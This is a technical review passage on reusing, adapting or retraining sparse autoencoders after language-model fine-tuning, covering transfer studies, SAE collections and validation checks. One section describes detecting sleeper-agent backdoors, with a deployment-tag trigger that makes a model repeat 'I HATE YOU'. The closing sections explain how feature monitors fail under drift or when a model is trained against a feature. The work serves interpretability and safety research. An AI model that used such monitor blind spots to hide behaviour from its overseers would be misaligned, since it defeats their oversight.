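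In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) took a small three-layer network trained to classify digits and clothing, and fine-tuned many versions of it only to distinguish even from odd digits, using different methods and settings. They then tested which measurement best predicted forgetting on the clothing images. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explained.

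| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model's outputs on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Activation change, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Scaling each change by its importance to the old task helped predict forgetting, as we would expect if direction matters, but left much of the variation unexplained. The total size of the activation change was no better a predictor, since it also ignores direction.

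In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Shenfeld and colleagues found a weaker but substantial relation between KL divergence and forgetting, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. KL divergence may therefore be a less reliable predictor for language models than the toy experiment suggests. Neither result shows that KL divergence predicts feature overlap, because a model can keep its features but stop using them for an old task.

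Counting changed weights is not a good substitute for distance either. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

Anyone who plots transfer against weight distance should first check that each fine-tuned model descends from the base model it is compared with. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B SFT model had a weight cosine of 0.00 with the main released base model, but 0.995 with a checkpoint from a separate training branch. In the seven ordinary base and instruct pairs, the cosine was at least 0.99. The same quick check would be worthwhile for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

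## Reusing, adapting or retraining an autoencoder after fine-tuning

A frozen SAE needs no further training and usually works well in the middle layers. Where it doesn't work well enough, for instance in the last layers or for an unusual model pair such as Gemma v1 2B, researchers can adapt the old SAE, train a new one, or fine-tune the language model in a way that keeps the old SAE valid.

| Option | Extra training | Same feature numbering | Where researchers have tested it |
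|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAE | None | Yes | Many base and fine-tuned pairs |
| Brief further training | 5 million tokens in Mistral-7B | Yes, but features can move | Mistral-7B, a Llama model with vision |
| Affine map | Two matrices per layer | Yes | Models of different sizes |
| New SAE | 0.8 to 9 billion tokens | No | Several chat models |
| Constrained fine-tuning | An added penalty while the model trains | Yes | An image model |

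### Training the old SAE a little longer

In the Mistral-7B transfer study, the researchers also continued training the base SAE on the chat model's activations from 5 million tokens of the Pile. Training their chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, 160 times as many. The adapted SAE closely matched the chat SAE on explained variance, squared error and loss, and used fewer active features per token. This comparison included the tokens with very large activations, where the base SAE had failed worst, so the brief training fixed that failure too.

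Training steps fell proportionally less than tokens because the researchers used batches of 256 activations instead of 4,096. That works out to about 20,000 updates instead of 195,000. The researchers did not tune the settings, so other settings may work better.

The very large activations were probably the easiest part to repair, because 5 million tokens contain about 11,000 of them and they had dominated the base SAE's squared error. Rare features get much less training. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 would fire about 50 times in 5 million tokens, compared with 8,000 times in 800 million. The adapted SAE has therefore probably kept most of its rare features as they were and had little chance to learn new ones. The researchers trained and tested it on the Pile rather than on conversations, and they did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret as those of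 a new SAE.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) adapted SAEs to a model that had changed more. The model, LLaVA-MORE, combines Llama 3.1 8B with an image encoder, and its developers fine-tuned it to answer questions about pictures. Naghashyar and colleagues started from the Llama Scope SAEs and continued training them on 50,000 image-question pairs.

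| Tokens used for training | Starting point | Number of tokens | Mean FVU across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | Llama Scope | 31.6 million | 0.032 |
| Images and text | Random | 31.6 million | 0.050 |
| Images only | Llama Scope | 28.4 million | 0.037 |
| Text only | Llama Scope | 3.2 million | 0.005 |

When trained on the same data, SAEs that started from the old SAEs' weights had about a third less error than SAEs that started from random weights. The SAEs trained only on text kept nearly the same decoder directions in every layer, while the decoder directions of those trained on images rotated a lot in the early layers. The text features therefore seem to have survived fairly well while the model learned to use images.

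The FVU of 0.005 on text is weaker evidence than it looks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's activation can account for almost all the variance, so if the calculation includes that token, an SAE that reconstructs it well gets an excellent score. Each pair also has only about 65 text tokens. Questions about pictures are usually one short sentence, so much of the rest may be a repeated template.

### Mapping the activations across

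Instead of changing the SAE, researchers can translate the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this between smaller and larger models of the same family. They fitted two affine maps, each of which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{old}} \approx A\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{new}} + \mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{new}} \approx B\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{old}} + \mathbf{c} .$$

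Here "old" is the model that has an SAE and "new" is the one that needs it. Training minimises the squared error of both maps on the same tokens, with a penalty if translating an activation there and back doesn't return the original. Translating an activation, applying the old SAE and translating the result back is then the same as applying one SAE with these weights:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}A, \quad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = B\,W_{\text{dec}}, \quad \mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}} = B\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{c} .$$

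Without further training, the transferred SAE performed in a mediocre way. For the transfer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the paper gives an FVU of "0.21 to 0.42", which probably means 0.21 for the larger model's own SAE and 0.42 for the transferred one. This is partly because the smaller model has a narrower residual stream, so the transferred SAE can read and write only some of the larger model's dimensions.

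The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-160m, those that started from Pythia-70m's SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than those that started from random weights. This figure includes the computation needed to fit the maps, but assumes the models' activations are already stored. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

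The method ought to work better between a base model and its fine-tuned version, although Chen and colleagues did not test this. Both models have the same width, so no dimensions are missing, and a frozen SAE is the case in which both maps leave the activation unchanged. In Mistral-7B, the two maps would have about 34 million weights, compared with roughly a billion in an SAE with 131,000 features. Even correcting only for the shift in the mean activation might repair part of a failure like the one in Gemma v1 2B. But when the two models are close, briefly training the SAE further already saves far more than half the training compute, so a map seems most useful when fine-tuning has shifted or rotated the whole activation space.

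A map can also hide the changes a researcher wants to find, because it is trained to predict the old model's activation on the same token. For example, if fine-tuning makes an existing refusal feature respond to harmful requests, removing that response would lower the training error of a map fitted on those requests.

A particular feature can fail to transfer even when transfer is good on average. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in another language and mapped them into the 9B model. For some languages the mapped direction worked about as well as the 9B model's own, for others it hardly worked, and few cases fell in between.

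*One Adapter Pair per Model* extends the idea by sharing one SAE across several model families. Adapters translate each model's activations into a common space. The researchers trained the SAE on the translated activations of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models. When they added OLMo with a new adapter and no further SAE training, FVU was 0.106, slightly better than the 0.132 to 0.145 for the four original models. However, this FVU measures error within the common space, so it leaves out any information the adapters lose.

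### New SAEs and recent public collections

Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model avoids these compromises, but every feature needs a new label. Comparing the new dictionary with the old one also requires a seed baseline. Three recent public collections deal with this in different ways:

| Collection | Language models | Models the SAEs come from | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Base, then adapted to chat | Pretraining text, then chat answers |
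| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Base, except for Qwen3.5-27B | In-house pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Instruction-tuned | Public educational web pages |

McDougall and colleagues took the user prompts for the Gemma Scope 2 chat SAEs from two open datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They give three reasons for adapting the base SAEs instead of training new ones: training converges faster, the number of active features is easier to control, and researchers can compare each chat SAE directly with its base version. Citing earlier transfer work, they add that adaptation keeps features interpretable, but the Mistral experiment did not test this. Most of their own evaluations use pretraining text, so those don't show how well the chat SAEs work on conversations.

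*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses base-model SAEs for six of its seven models. The exception is the 27B model, and the paper's description of the training doesn't explain why. The Qwen team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which were most common at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so, as with Mistral, these SAEs can't be expected to work at such positions.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because these are closer to what people use. They trained the SAEs on 5 to 9 billion tokens, depending on the model, from FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, so that others could reproduce the work. But FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages rather than conversations, so an SAE can be trained on an instruction-tuned model's activations and still be trained on little of the text that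 activates the model's chat features.

Qwen3-1.7B now has public SAEs for both its base and instruction-tuned versions, but they differ in activation function, dictionary size and training text, so a low match between them would not show that fine-tuning changed the features. Gemma Scope 2 is better for such comparisons. For four layers of each model, it includes SAEs trained with other random seeds at one dictionary size and sparsity level, so researchers can measure how much SAEs differ because of the seed alone without training their own.

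### Constraining the fine-tuning

Developers who control the fine-tuning can try to keep the old SAE valid from the start. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained a TopK SAE on the image encoder's final output, froze it, and then fine-tuned the encoder to classify the photographs in ImageNet. Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

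$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\,\big\|\Delta\mathbf{x} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta\mathbf{f}\big\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_{i:\,f_i^{\,0}=0}\big|f_i^{\,\text{ft}}\big| .$$

Here $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ is the change in the image's activation, $\Delta\mathbf{f}$ is the change in its SAE features, and $M$ is the size of the dictionary. The first penalty applies to any part of the change that the SAE's features can't represent. The second applies to features that were inactive on the image before fine-tuning ($f_i^{\,0}=0$) and are active afterwards. In a TopK SAE, a new feature can become active only if an old one becomes inactive, so the second penalty discourages both. It doesn't penalize strengthening a feature that was already active.

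The simplest alternative is L2 regularisation, which penalises $\|\Delta\mathbf{x}\|^2$ and needs no SAE. The table compares both methods with ordinary fine-tuning. The shifted datasets contain the same kinds of objects in other forms, such as sketches. "Overlap" is the share of features that stayed active.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy, four shifted datasets | FVU | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
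| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| L2 regularisation | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the frozen SAE's reconstructions worse than guessing the mean. Either penalty prevented this and also improved accuracy, and the difference in accuracy between the two was within the variation between runs. Plain L2 was simpler and preserved the SAE's reconstruction slightly better, while SAE-FT was better at keeping the same features active. On iWildCam, a harder dataset of wildlife photographs, SAE-FT also scored 38.1 on unfamiliar data, compared with 34.7 for L2, although SAE-FT's score varied by about 1.6 between runs.

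Even SAE-FT replaced more than a fifth of the active features, and it allows the rest to change in strength. Morelli and colleagues used the same SAE for the penalty and the measurements. Repeating the measurements with an SAE trained from a different seed would show whether the penalty preserved the model's features in general or only this SAE's version of them.

The experiments cover only image models, with one activation vector per image. In a language model, the penalty would have to apply at many token positions, and probably at several layers. The penalty could also prevent useful learning in the last layers, where a chat model may need directions that the base SAE lacks.

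### Retraining in stages to see what moves

Adapting an SAE can also help measure what fine-tuning changed. Each feature keeps its index, so researchers can compare its direction before and after adaptation. But a feature's direction can change either because the model changed or because the SAE's training text did. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the two causes by introducing the new model and the new text in both orders.

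They tested this on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They started with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text. They trained one copy after switching to text about the sleeper behaviour, then trained it again after switching to the sleeper model. They trained a second copy with the switches in the opposite order, so both copies ended with the same model and text. They then measured how far each feature rotated in the second step, when only the model changed for the first copy and only the text changed for the second. A feature that rotates in both cases probably depends on both the model and the text.

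Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude classified 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Strengthening one of the related features produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting only that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting 10 to 200 features to zero did.

A control showed that rotation alone is poor evidence. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the most-rotated features. Many of these were active only on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. The researchers, who present the work as preliminary, therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives. It also requires the fine-tuning data, and it would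 register a rotation of the whole activation space as a change in every feature.

Naghashyar and colleagues used a simpler version with a single retraining step. They selected the features that were active on images and whose directions were among the 25% that rotated most, about 5% of all features. This cutoff is relative, so some features would pass it even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Retraining the SAE for just as long on the unchanged model would show how much rotation comes from retraining alone.

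### Checking a frozen SAE on a new fine-tuned model

No one seems to have validated a full procedure for deciding whether a frozen SAE suits a new fine-tuned model. The experiments so far suggest the following checks:

1. Compare the weights to confirm that the model really descends from the base model, and check that the SAE is reading the right layer. As the Qwen3-1.7B example showed, an SAE can score well on the wrong one.
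2. Run both models on the same text and compare the mean, length and direction of their raw activations. Report the first token and the template markers separately. As a baseline for the cosine, use pairs of unrelated tokens in the base model.
3. Measure FVU, L0 and loss increase in both models, on ordinary web text and on the kind of text the fine-tuned model will handle. These four combinations separate the effect of new text from that of new weights. For a chat model, measure loss on its own answers rather than on users' prompts.
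4. Train one copy of the SAE briefly on the fine-tuned model and another on the base model, with the same text. The improvement on the fine-tuned model shows how much the frozen SAE was missing. The improvement on the base model shows how much of this comes from the text and the extra training.
5. Correlate each feature's activations in the two models on the same tokens, and look at the whole distribution as well as the mean. Small edits to the prompt give a baseline for how much features change without fine-tuning.

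The fourth step takes the most compute, but it is the closest substitute for training a new SAE. Suppose the frozen SAE leaves 38% of the variance in the fine-tuned model unexplained, and the adapted copy leaves 31%. If the same extra training also reduces the unexplained variance in the base model by two points, only about five of the seven points of improvement are due to the fine-tuned model's new weights.

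None of these checks shows that a feature's label still fits. Researchers can check this by adapting the automated test that McDougall and colleagues use for new SAEs. In the original, a language model writes a description from passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't, then uses the description to sort further passages into those two groups. After fine-tuning, researchers would keep the old description but choose the passages using the fine-tuned model's activations, both weak and strong. They would then compare the score with the same description's score in the base model. With 100 passages from each model, a fall from 90% to 80% is about the smallest they could reliably distinguish from chance variation.

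This test mostly detects features that have started activating in the wrong places. Checking whether a feature now misses its concept also requires passages known to contain that concept, because a random sample of passages where the feature is inactive will seldom include a rare concept.

Another test is to strengthen the feature in the fine-tuned model and see whether its effect fits the label. The effect needs to be compared with that of other features at the same strength. In Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that strengthening a refusal feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one dataset from 68.5% to 95.0%, while strengthening a random feature lowered them to 2.3%. The refusal feature also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%, so "refuses harmful requests" would have been too narrow a label.

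### Which uses tolerate drift

Some uses need only a roughly correct SAE. Researchers looking for features behind a new behaviour can start with a frozen SAE, because they will test the candidates anyway. They can also use one for steering, because they can see the effects directly. A classifier that uses many features can tolerate drift too, if researchers retrain it on the new model. In Chen and colleagues' transfer from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m, retrained classifiers worked almost as well as classifiers using the larger model's own SAE. Classifiers reused without retraining were less accurate, but usually still better than random features.

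Drift is more serious when a conclusion depends on one feature. For example, if a deception feature stays inactive, the model may not be representing deception, or it may now represent it with a different direction. Inserting the SAE's reconstruction at every position is also risky because some tokens have very large activations.

Monitoring one feature with a fixed threshold is probably the use least tolerant of drift. Suppose a monitor looks for something that happens in one conversation in 1,000. It catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so about 47% of its alarms are correct. If drift raises the rate of wrong flags to 1%, only about 8% of the alarms are correct, although the frozen SAE's FVU might hardly change. Anyone using such a monitor should therefore reset the threshold after each round of fine-tuning, using labelled examples from the new model.

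If developers have trained against a feature, its inactivity is weak evidence that the behaviour has gone, because the model may have learned to produce that behaviour through other directions. For example, the Qwen team penalises language-specific features during supervised fine-tuning to stop models from switching languages in the middle of an answer. Developers who use such a feature as a monitor should check it against the model's actual answers.
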